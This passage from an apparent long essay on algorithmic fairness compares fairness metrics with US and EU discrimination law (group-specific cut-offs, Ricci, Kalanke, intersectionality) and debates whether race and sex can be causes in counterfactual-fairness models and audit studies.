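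Computer scientists have used "procedural fairness" for the question of which input features a model relies on. In law, the term concerns the institution around the decision, including whether someone can contest it. Xiang and Raji give no case to illustrate the difference, but *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) describes one that fits. The EU's Court of Justice considered a credit score that SCHUFA, a German agency, supplied to a bank. The court held that the score counted as an automated decision if it played an important role in the bank's choice. The scoring then had to meet the conditions that data protection law sets for such decisions, such as the applicant's explicit consent. Checking only whether the score used acceptable features would not have addressed what the agency owed the applicant.

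Xiang and Raji support each charge with only a few citations, so their short paper establishes that these misreadings occur but not how often. They also misread the law themselves, reversing the rule on disparate impact when they write that an employer can be liable if the claimant *cannot* identify a less discriminatory alternative.

### Two aims for discrimination law

Legal scholars attribute two aims to discrimination law. One is anti-classification, the principle that nobody should sort people by protected attributes. The other is anti-subordination, the principle that the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if this requires treating them differently. A rule that excludes Black applicants violates both principles, but a rule that favours Black applicants can serve the second while violating the first.

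A developer who deletes race from the data or applies a single cut-off to everybody follows anti-classification. Using separate cut-offs for different groups assumes that classifying people is sometimes acceptable. The usual justification is anti-subordination, though Xiang and Raji find that papers seldom say so. Some methods use race to train a model but not to score applicants. These methods are meant to narrow the gap between groups while still following anti-classification when the decision is made.

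Demographic parity fits anti-subordination less well than it may appear. It requires equal selection rates regardless of which group is worse off or why, and a company can satisfy it by rejecting more people from the favoured group.

Strict anti-classification can also disadvantage minority applicants. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, adapt an example from Dwork and colleagues in which a technology company predicts performance from the number of optional computer science courses an applicant took. Minority students took fewer because they felt alienated in the classes. The number predicts performance well for the majority but hardly at all for the minority. A model without access to race gives the courses the same weight for everyone, so the company rejects many strong minority applicants. If the model can weight the courses differently by group, its predictions become more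 accurate and the company hires more of those applicants.

US constitutional law has nevertheless moved towards anti-classification. Seattle's school district used race as a tiebreaker when a popular school's racial balance differed too much from the district's. The rule could favour white or nonwhite pupils, depending on the school. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2007 and declined to treat well-meant classifications differently from harmful ones.

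### Separate cut-offs under US law

Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting a model's decisions can set a different cut-off for each group. Suppose an employer scores applicants by how likely they are to do a job well, and the score is calibrated in both groups.

| Score | Group a: applicants | Group a: would do well | Group b: applicants | Group b: would do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
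| 0.6 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 65 | 13 |

With a cut-off of 0.8 for everyone, the employer hires 40 of the 60 good workers in group a (67%) but only 20 of the 39 in group b (51%). If it lowers group b's cut-off to 0.6, it hires 26 of the 39, also 67%, and satisfies equal opportunity. But it still rejects 25 people in group a who scored 0.6, all of whom it would have hired if they had belonged to group b.

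*Case Study* (2020) describes a practical example, in which a team worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office to predict who would reoffend, so that social services could reach those people. The model's list of the 150 people at highest risk under-represented Hispanic people, and the team explored slightly different cut-offs for each racial or ethnic group.

In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans adjusting employment test scores or cut-offs by race, a practice known as "race-norming". Ho and Xiang add that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would stop a lender from using separate cut-offs. They compare a public body's use of separate cut-offs to the points in *Gratz*. The two are arithmetically equivalent, since lowering group b's cut-off from 0.8 to 0.6 has the same effect as adding 0.2 to each of its members' scores.

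A private employer might defend its cut-offs as an affirmative action plan. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020), Jason Bent finds this the most plausible defence of race-aware models. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who made up 39% of the local labour force but 1.83% of the plant's skilled craftworkers. The Court stressed that the plan was temporary, did not require white workers to be dismissed and left places open to them. A cut-off adopted only to equalise true positive rates, with no such history of under-representation and no end date, would be much harder to defend.

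#### Two readings of Ricci

The case computer scientists discuss most is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded a fire department promotion exam because the results differed by race. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, which the city could have justified only with a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

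On a broad reading, the case puts most corrections made after finding a gap at legal risk. Joshua Kroll and colleagues suggested in 2017 that it might prohibit adjusting an algorithm after the fact on the basis of protected characteristics. Banks and colleagues consider an employer that finds its model favours white applicants, then either retrains it on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. They think a court could treat either step as discriminatory, although they believe it should not.

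Kim reads *Ricci* narrowly and argues that the injury came from upsetting the expectations of particular people who had prepared for an announced exam. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) adds that New Haven had given candidates three months to study and a guide to the chapters that the questions came from. Job applicants cannot have prepared in this way for a hiring model that does not yet exist. The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Buffalo, which had replaced a promotion exam partly to get more racially balanced results. The court reasoned that the claimant had suffered no race-based action of the kind in *Ricci*.

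Kim has the better account of what the Court decided, but even she thinks that cut-offs which fix each group's share of the places, like the separate ones here, are probably unlawful. She also thinks that any mechanical use of race to reach a numerical goal invites scrutiny. In the example, the 25 rejected people can show exactly what they lost because of their group.

The disagreement matters for less direct methods. Kim thinks a developer may collect more data on an under-represented group, or drop supervisors' ratings that score Black employees below equally productive colleagues. A developer may also choose a different outcome to predict. One health-care algorithm predicted patients' medical spending to find those who needed extra help. Spending was lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Predicting chronic illness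 instead greatly reduced the disparity. Kim is less sure about software that automatically removes features until a gap between groups disappears, and advises designers to have a reason for removing each feature.

Her argument also relies on causation. Different data or settings produce equally good models that select different people, so there is no single correct model that would have existed if nobody had considered race. One study found that removing a single person from the training data could change the predictions for up to 7% of the others. A rejected applicant therefore cannot easily prove that they lost the job because of concern about race. Kim reports that Bent's answer is to remove the fairness constraint, run the model again and compare the results. His test works well for a constraint that a developer can switch off, such as a separate cut-off, but much less well for a decision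 to collect better data.

#### After Students for Fair Admissions

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at public and private universities. Xiang and Raji wrote in 2019 that universities could consider race as one of many factors in judging an individual. In 2022, Kim also used *Grutter* to show that the Constitution sometimes allows racial classifications. Both points are out of date for admissions. Kim's main argument still holds because it concerns steps that do not classify anyone by race.

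*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) applies a similar distinction to the Harvard ruling. The Court objected to race as a "determinative tip" for individual applicants, whereas a developer who compares the racial effects of several models makes no decision about any individual. Under this distinction, the Court's objection applies to separate cut-offs, because group membership decides the result for everyone who scored 0.6.

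Courts may not keep this distinction. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a school's race-neutral admissions policy. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that even a neutral policy can be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change a school's racial composition. If a majority adopted that view, choosing a model for its smaller racial gap would be open to the same challenge. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test for variables that stand in for race, whether a lender uses them to exclude people or a university uses them to increase diversity.

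Banks and colleagues see a further warning in *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), a case about drawing voting districts. Congress had written a test based on effects into the Voting Rights Act, but the Court limited race-conscious remedies under the Act largely to cases with evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. Five weeks later, an unsigned order referred to "our colorblind Constitution". *Callais* does not change employment law, but Banks and colleagues warn that courts could extend it to hiring models.

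Ho and Xiang identified one remaining option for public bodies. Courts have allowed governments to use race in awarding contracts when they had strong evidence of their own past discrimination. By analogy, a city could adjust a model to the extent that its own conduct caused the present gap. The city would need evidence of what caused the gap, which a comparison of error rates does not provide.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

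EU law defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably on a protected ground than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Computer scientists often equate the two with disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) points out that direct discrimination covers more than disparate treatment, because it does not require discriminatory intent.

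The available defences depend on whether discrimination is direct or indirect. A defendant can justify direct discrimination only under a few exceptions in the legislation. An indirectly discriminatory rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Court of Justice considered a rule that police recruits must be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excludes most women. To justify such a rule, a police force would have to show that height is a suitable way of achieving a legitimate aim, such as recruiting officers who can do physical work. If a fitness test would serve that aim and exclude fewer women, the force must use the test instead.

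Weerts and colleagues apply these rules to three well-known systems. In one, the Dutch tax administration used a model to detect fraud in claims for childcare benefit, with Dutch citizenship as one risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory, but treated it as indirect discrimination even though it looks direct. Entitlement depended on residence as well as nationality, so the administration could have used a less harmful factor that combined the two, for instance by recognising valid residence permits. A programmer who assumes that using a sensitive feature always counts as direct discrimination would also have concluded that the use of nationality was discriminatory, but for the wrong reason.

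Amazon developed a recruitment model that penalised applications mentioning a women's chess team or an all-women's college. Amazon says it never used the model, but Weerts and colleagues ask what would have happened if it had used it in the EU. The Court of Justice has treated pregnancy as inseparable from sex, so rejecting someone for being pregnant is direct discrimination, but it did not treat country of birth as inseparable from ethnic origin. If attendance at a women's college is inseparable from sex, Amazon could not defend the model by its accuracy. If it is separable, Amazon could try that defence, but "accuracy" would mean agreement with its past hiring decisions, and if those favoured men, a model could be accurate by favouring men too.

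The third analysis concerns *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for identifying gender from photographs failed most often on darker-skinned women. Whether such poor service counts as discrimination is unsettled. In a related Dutch case, a student complained that exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided in a 2022 interim judgment that her experience, together with published research on face recognition, was enough to require the university to prove that it had not discriminated.

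#### Quotas and corrections

Separate cut-offs would also face legal difficulties in the EU. The Court of Justice allows employers to prefer members of an under-represented group only as a tiebreaker between similarly qualified candidates, and only if the other candidate's individual circumstances can override the preference. It rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* and accepted one with such an exception in *Marschall*. In *Abrahamsson*, it struck down a policy of hiring a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

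In the hiring example, the ten people from group b who benefit have the same score as the 25 people the employer rejects, so the employer might describe the lower cut-off as a tiebreaker. But the rule is automatic, like the one in *Kalanke*. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts and colleagues suggest that an employer might treat scores within 0.05 of each other as equal and have a person review each preference. They add that judges may find it hard to tell whether candidates with such close scores are really equally qualified.

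They also argue, much as Kim does, that many corrections are not preferential treatment. If recruiters have underrated women, a model trained on their decisions gives men an unfair advantage, and removing that advantage prevents discrimination. The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether recommending dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others would be preferential treatment. The Institute said it would not be, and that Breeze had to take measures.

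This argument depends on facts that an employer cannot learn from the data alone. A lower hiring rate for women might reflect prejudice in the records, unequal education or both. Forcing the rates to match corrects for prejudice only if prejudice explains the whole gap. Otherwise, it may go beyond correction and give preference to women. An employer needs outside evidence, such as a comparison of the recruiters' ratings with later performance.

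EU law also places stricter limits than the formulas do on how an employer can achieve equality. In the hiring example, the employer could satisfy equal opportunity by keeping group b's cut-off and turning away enough good workers from group a to lower that group's rate to 51%. The Court of Justice has held that the disadvantaged group must receive the favoured group's benefits until a government or employer adopts a new equal arrangement.

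### Contextual judgment and checkable rules

EU law does not specify what value of a fairness metric is sufficient. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim compensation for dismissal. The Court of Justice thought this did not appear to show a "considerably smaller percentage" of women. In the police case, it found that the height rule disadvantaged "far more women than men" without setting a threshold.

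Even a consistent threshold for the ratio of two rates would not show whether a measure makes an existing inequality worse, which can matter to the result. One case concerned a cut to large pensions, which mostly affected older men. The Advocate General, who advises the court, reasoned that this pattern came from an existing inequality, since men earned more and held more of the senior posts. The cut did not make that inequality worse, so in the Advocate General's view it needed less justification. A gap of the same size might need much more justification if it deepened a group's disadvantage.

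Defenders of fixed rules can reply that somebody has to decide before a system goes into use, when no judge is available. People rarely learn that an algorithm has treated them worse than others, so few cases reach a court and clarify the law. Weerts and colleagues themselves criticise the Court of Justice as inconsistent, and acknowledge that the vagueness of "particular disadvantage" makes it hard both to comply and to bring a claim. Without an agreed test, a company can also calculate several metrics and publish the one it passes, which Meding (2025) calls "fairness hacking" in *It's complicated*.

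These are strong reasons for rules about what a company must measure and disclose, but weaker reasons for setting a pass mark. Sandra Wachter and colleagues have proposed a metric designed to fit the EU court's reasoning. It is a type of conditional demographic parity, which compares selection rates among people who share some relevant characteristic. A university, for example, would compare men and women who applied to the same course, so a gap caused by one sex applying to more competitive courses would not count against it. The calculation is easy to check, but someone still has to decide whether the choice of course justifies the gap.

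The EU's AI Act of 2024 could provide some of the missing rules. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring. But it does not define bias, and Meding expects technical standards to make its requirements more specific. It is easier to write a standard for testing a system than one for deciding which disadvantages are proportionate.

Amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028 for one category. The amendments also widened permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the earlier permission covered only providers of high-risk systems and that the wider one requires "strict necessity".

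ECNL's *AI Omnibus* objects that this weakens data protection and that companies have other ways to address discrimination. The second point is true of some remedies, but a company cannot calculate selection or error rates by ethnic group without knowing or estimating people's ethnicity. The EU is making such data easier to use, while the EEOC plans to stop collecting much of it.

### Black women and single categories

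The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described a gap in US discrimination law in 1989. Black women often lost their cases if they could not show discrimination against Black people in general or women in general. An employer could defend itself by pointing to the Black men and white women it had hired. Crenshaw's work gave rise to the study of intersectionality, and many fairness audits have the same blind spot. Here is an invented company that hires 200 of 500 applicants:

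| Hired | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 120 of 320 | 40 of 80 | 160 of 400 |
| Women | 40 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 40 of 100 |
| Total | 160 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 200 of 500 |

The selection rate is 40% for white people, Black people, men and women, so the company satisfies demographic parity exactly for both race and sex. But it has hired no Black women. If each of the 20 Black women had a 40% chance of being hired, the probability that none would be hired is less than 1 in 25,000.

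Subgroup metrics solve this part of the problem by comparing combinations of attributes, as *Gender Shades* did with skin tone and gender. The EU's Court of Justice was more restrictive in *Parris*, where it held that a combination of age and sexual orientation could not amount to discrimination if the claimant could not prove discrimination on either ground alone. According to Meding, how far the court recognises intersectional discrimination is an open question.

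But the number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Ten attributes with two values each produce 1,024 subgroups, many of them too small for a reliable comparison. If only five Black women had applied to the invented company, it would have rejected all five by chance about 8% of the time.

A count also does not explain why Black women were excluded. The company might recruit men for its factory and women for its office, and reject Black women from both for different reasons. Xiang and Raji criticize computer scientists for treating intersectionality as adding categories together and overlooking how the disadvantages combine in a person's life. A subgroup metric can show a lawyer where to look, but the lawyer still needs to find out how the company recruits.

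Arithmetic also does not show which subgroups matter. A model can sort people by combinations of traits that no law mentions, and Banks and colleagues quote two legal scholars who give web browser and apartment number as examples. The same metric can be used to compare residents of odd- and even-numbered apartments, or Black women and white men. The second comparison matters more because of Black women's history and present treatment, which a column labelled "race" or "sex" does not record.

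## What a race or a sex is, and whether it can be a cause

The criteria in the earlier sections mostly treat race and sex as labels for sorting people into groups whose rates can be compared. In 2017 computer scientists began to propose criteria based on causes, which test whether a person would have received the same decision if they had been of another race or sex. Many people think of discrimination in this way, and US courts use a similar test. But to apply such a criterion, a researcher has to say what else about the person would change along with their race or sex, and that depends on what a race or a sex is. Sociologists, philosophers and legal scholars had been arguing about this for decades.

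### A university with two departments

The standard example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments the gap vanished, and women sometimes did slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use the case to examine causal methods. Here is a simpler, invented version:

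| | Men: applied | Men: admitted | Women: applied | Women: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 70 | 35 | 30 | 15 |
| History | 30 | 6 | 70 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 41 | 100 | 29 |

Maths admits 50% of its applicants and history 20%, whatever their sex, yet the university admits 41% of the men and 29% of the women.

A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the method, draws three arrows for this case: from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex straight to admission. Each variable with an arrow pointing to it has an equation. If A is the applicant's sex, C the department, D the decision and U the background factors that the diagram leaves unexplained, the equations are

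C = f(A, U)

D = g(A, C, U)

An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. To find the direct effect of sex, a researcher can set C to maths for everyone, then set A first to male and then to female, and compare the admission rates. Only the sex on the form changes. The rate is 50% both times, so the direct effect is zero. The whole gap of 12 percentage points is an indirect effect through the choice of department. Pearl interprets the direct effect as intentional discrimination, so by his measure this university does not discriminate.

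### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion that also counts indirect effects. A decision is counterfactually fair if each person would have had the same chance of it in a world where their protected attribute was different:

P(D(A←a) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D(A←b) = d | X = x, A = a)

X stands for the person's other recorded features, here the department. D(A←b) is the decision the equations give for someone with the same background factors when A is set to b. The condition must hold for every decision d and every alternative b.

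Suppose that U measures how much applicants like maths, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that men and women are spread evenly along it. Men apply to maths if they score above 30, but women only if they score above 70, perhaps because their teachers discouraged them. If a woman applied to history, a researcher first infers from that choice that her score is between 0 and 70. The researcher then sets her sex to male and works out the consequences. As a man, she would have applied to maths if she scored above 30, which has a probability of four in seven, so her chance of admission would have been 37% instead of 20%. The university is therefore not counterfactually fair, although neither department treats men and women differently.

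A decision satisfies the criterion if it depends only on factors that the protected attribute does not influence. Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 US law students. They wanted to predict first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades, but believed that all three were biased by race and sex. They assumed a hidden variable, "knowledge", which affects all three and does not depend on race or sex. They estimated it for each student and predicted first-year grades from it alone. The typical error was 0.929, only about 6% larger than the 0.873 of a model that used everything, including race and sex. The predictions satisfy the criterion provided the assumed model is right.

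Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to test, even by experiment. In the university example, U might measure defiance of convention instead of a liking for maths. Women who score above 70 would then apply to maths and men who score above 70 to history, which fits the table just as well. Suppose the university admits only the women who chose maths and the men who chose history, 30 of each. If U measures defiance, the university has admitted everyone above 70, whatever their sex, and is counterfactually fair. If U measures a liking for maths, the university would have refused all of those women had they been men.

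The admission rule, though odd, helps with a disagreement about what counterfactual fairness adds to equal selection rates. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm has equal selection rates, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal selection rates counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that causal models which fit the same data can give different verdicts on the same algorithm. Silva helped write the original definition and so has an interest in defending it, but the admission rule supports his reply, because it selects 30% of each sex under both accounts and is counterfactually fair under only one. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone who applies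 the criterion must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one.

### Race and sex as social positions

The equations require a value for A but do not define A. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) summarises the constructivist view held by most social scientists who study race. On this view, slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation produced the racial categories of the United States and made certain physical features into marks of status. Skin colour helps people recognise the category, but the category is a position in a set of social relations. Being a tenant is a simpler example of such a position. It has real effects on someone's life, but nobody could discover it by examining their body.

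Constructivists disagree about what makes up a person's race or sex. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, distinguish a thin view from a thick one. On the thin view, a person's race consists only of appearance and ancestry, though society made those features important. On the thick view, social facts are part of a person's race. The philosopher Charles Mills, for instance, listed seven criteria that people use to decide someone's race, including culture, experience and whether others know of the person's ancestry. Sally Haslanger defined a woman as someone who is systematically subordinated and is marked out for this treatment by bodily features that others take as signs of a female role in reproduction.

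One objection to the thick view is that it implies people could change their race by moving house or choosing another university. Mossé and colleagues answer that something can be part of a person's race without being enough, by itself, to change it. Some philosophers reject constructivism and identify races with genetic clusters. The argument against causal models depends on the thick view, so readers who hold either of the other views have less reason to accept the argument.

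### Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument

Lily Hu was a doctoral student in applied mathematics and philosophy when the paper appeared, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann is a law professor and sociologist. Their argument begins with modularity, the requirement that each arrow in a causal diagram represent a separate mechanism, which someone could in principle change without changing the others. For example, fixing every applicant's department must not alter how admissions tutors respond to an applicant's sex. Without modularity, a researcher could not separate direct from indirect effects.

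A diagram with an arrow from sex to department therefore assumes that "female" on a form would mean exactly what it means now even if that arrow disappeared and men and women chose departments alike.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this. In their view, sex as a social status partly consists of patterns such as who applies to maths, or, as they put it, "math is a male-y thing". The relation is constitutive rather than causal, just as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule rather than cause it. If a diagram showed Catholicism as a cause of attending Sunday Mass, modularity would imply that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing Catholicism or its other effects. That is clearly wrong, because the Mass is part of what Catholicism is.

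They support the claim about sex by asking why anyone prohibits sex discrimination. Suppose sex were merely a bodily trait, like attached earlobes. A tutor who rejected applicants for their earlobes would be unkind or irrational, but we would not need a special concept of earlobe discrimination. We would need one if people with attached earlobes were routinely steered away from maths and towards the humanities. The patterns that a causal diagram lists as effects of sex are therefore what make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

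Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a researcher cannot vary "sex alone", and that separating direct from indirect effects does not settle whether an admissions process discriminates. A researcher who holds the department fixed has already judged that unequal results are acceptable when they come from the choice of department. The causal diagram makes this moral judgment look like a fact about mechanisms. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still want formal models, but ones that show which social facts make up a category such as sex. They only outline this alternative.

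Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is more convincing about whole societies than about single decisions. If women everywhere applied to maths as often as men, the meaning of being a woman would probably change. But if one applicant ticks a different box for sex, society stays the same, and it makes sense to ask whether the tutor would have decided differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass without changing Catholicism, but reply that researchers study individuals to learn how categories work in general. This is a good reply to someone who wants to know what admission rates would be if men and women chose alike, but it does not show that the question about one tutor is meaningless. They also offer no test for deciding which supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is.

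Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. In one paragraph they call it "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex cannot be causes, and describe an intervention on race as shorthand for many smaller changes that nobody could make all at once. They cite a supporting commentary from an epidemiology journal but no sociology of race. This is fair evidence of omission, but sociologists have a similar problem. Kohler-Hausmann cites a review of sixty years of American sociology, which found that many researchers who profess constructivism do not build it into their methods.

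### Matched applications

Social scientists have tried to isolate the effect of race with audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applicants or applications that differ only in a sign of race. The best known is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan. Mullainathan later helped prove the 2016 theorem on calibrated risk scores.

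Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They usually sent each employer four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a name common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a name common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They chose the first names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names that people did not associate with the expected race.

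Of the 2,435 résumés with white-sounding names, 9.65% led to a call or email about an interview, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. The difference was about as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. Stronger résumés raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones, an increase that chance could easily explain. The gap is much harder to see in single advertisements. About 83% of employers called nobody, 8.4% favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding ones.

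Bertrand and Mullainathan list several weaknesses in their study. They measured interview invitations rather than job offers, many people find work through acquaintances rather than advertisements, and some employers may not have noticed what a name suggested. They also varied names, not race, and many Black Americans do not have names as distinctive as those in the study. A name might also suggest social class, but they found little relation between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose it.

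Larger experiments have since found a similar pattern. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance that an employer would contact the applicant by 2.1 percentage points. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated.

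#### Kohler-Hausmann's objection

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination, but denies that they do so by isolating race. Suppose a researcher gives a Black and a white applicant the same high school diploma. Because of segregation, schools in Black neighbourhoods are on average worse, and an employer who knows this may take the same diploma to mean different things. The researcher could instead give both applicants a diploma from a well-known white school, but then the Black applicant would be unusual. A diploma from an integrated school does not solve the problem either if the city has hardly any integrated schools. So the researcher has to use knowledge of how race works to decide what counts as equal qualifications.

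Her example for sex is a man and a woman who attend interviews in identical skirts. They differ in more than sex, because a skirt means something different on a man. Whether rejecting the man counts as discrimination depends on what employers may fairly expect people to wear.

Employers rewarded better résumés only weakly when the names on them sounded Black. This fits her view that race changes what a qualification means, though other explanations would fit too.

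Kohler-Hausmann argues that people recognise the result of an audit study as discrimination because they already believe that applicants with these qualifications deserve equal treatment, whatever their race. A difference in treatment is not enough on its own. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the claimants' expert estimated that an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had a chance above 36% if treated as white and above 95% if treated as African American. Kohler-Hausmann argues that one could accept these figures and still disagree about whether Harvard had done wrong. *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) makes a related point about names. Researchers compare Greg with Jamal rather than Katie with Claire, although employers might prefer Katies for no reason, and only the history behind the names explains this choice.

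### Whether race can still be a cause

Statisticians doubted that race could be a cause long before fair machine learning was a field. In 1986 Paul Holland argued that an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment, because changing it would produce a different person. His objection concerns what an experimenter can manipulate in practice, whereas Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's would remain even if an experimenter could change anything. Mossé and colleagues set out the newer argument as three claims: direct racial discrimination occurs only if a person's race causes worse treatment; race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular; and race is socially constructed in a way that violates modularity. If all three are true, causal models cannot represent racial discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that racial discrimination is a matter of causation, so they need not conclude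 that it does not exist.

Greiner and Rubin suggested in 2011 that the cause is the employer's perception of race, which a researcher can change by changing a name, rather than race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) say this is now the main view in research on causal inference. It works for a single decision, but Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that race may also have affected an applicant's qualifications years earlier, which the current employer's perception cannot explain. Mossé and colleagues add that perceptions are no easier to separate, because an employer who believes an applicant is Black may also view the applicant's university differently.

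Sen and Wasow proposed in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", such as skin colour, neighbourhood and dialect, and that researchers should vary one element at a time. Kohler-Hausmann replies that separating one element from the bundle may change the others. If researchers sent a city's employers enough résumés from people named Jamal, they could change what those employers infer from the name.

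Weinberger accepts that race may be socially constructed but denies that it therefore consists of its signs. On this view, a name signals race much as a uniform signals a profession, and an experimenter can change the signal without changing race, so race can satisfy modularity. Mossé and colleagues object that Weinberger would have to treat schooling, wealth and subordination as mere signals too. Only appearance and ancestry would then remain as parts of race, which is the thin view, so Weinberger would be rejecting the thick view instead of answering it.

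#### Two levels of description

Mossé and colleagues accept all three claims about race but reject the argument's assumption that every variable must appear in the same model. They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. One model describes objects by shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan, turquoise) and another by colour (red, blue). A single diagram cannot combine them with an arrow from colour to shade, because an object cannot change from red to blue and stay crimson. But a rule called an alignment can connect the models by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

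The alignment is causally consistent if changing the shade and then translating the result into a colour gives the same result as translating first and then changing the colour. For this bird, changing any red shade to any blue one stops the pecking. So "it pecked because the object was red" is a correct causal statement, even though being red is just being one of the red shades.

They treat race in the same way. A detailed model contains a person's name, appearance, family history and schooling, and a simpler one contains race, which summarises them. Changing someone's race means changing some of these details. The two are not modular with respect to each other, but that does no harm because they never appear in the same diagram. An audit study then relies on this equation:

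P(callback | race set to white) − P(callback | race set to Black) = P(callback | white-sounding name) − P(callback | Black-sounding name)

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the right-hand side is 3.2 percentage points. The left-hand side is the same only if the alignment is at least approximately consistent. That is uncertain, because there are many ways to change the race a résumé suggests. Replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, might have a different effect from replacing Greg with Jamal.

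Consistency can fail in the invented university. Suppose that the sex on the form and the choice of department are both part of what sex is. Changing an applicant from a man in maths to a woman in maths does not affect the chance of admission, but changing him to a woman in history lowers it by 30 percentage points. Both are changes from man to woman, so there is no single effect of sex until someone decides which comparison matters.

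Mossé and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether race has effects consistent enough to count as one cause across many settings. They also require that the people compared be relevant to what is fair. The Jamals who could have a given résumé may be few and atypical, so a researcher needs a reason to care about that comparison.

Their reply refutes the claim that a constructed category cannot appear in a causal model. Kohler-Hausmann's other point largely holds, because people still have to make a moral judgment before they can measure discrimination. But the framework makes that judgment easier to find and dispute, since a researcher has to write down which details make up race and which of them the study varies.

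It also separates two questions that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument treats as one. The first is whether the university would have admitted a particular woman it rejected if she had been a man. The second is whether it would have admitted her if being a woman had involved no discouragement from maths. Mossé and colleagues call a yes to the first attribute discrimination and a yes to the second norm discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann care mainly about the norms, but the question about norms is still causal.

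### The "but for" test in US law

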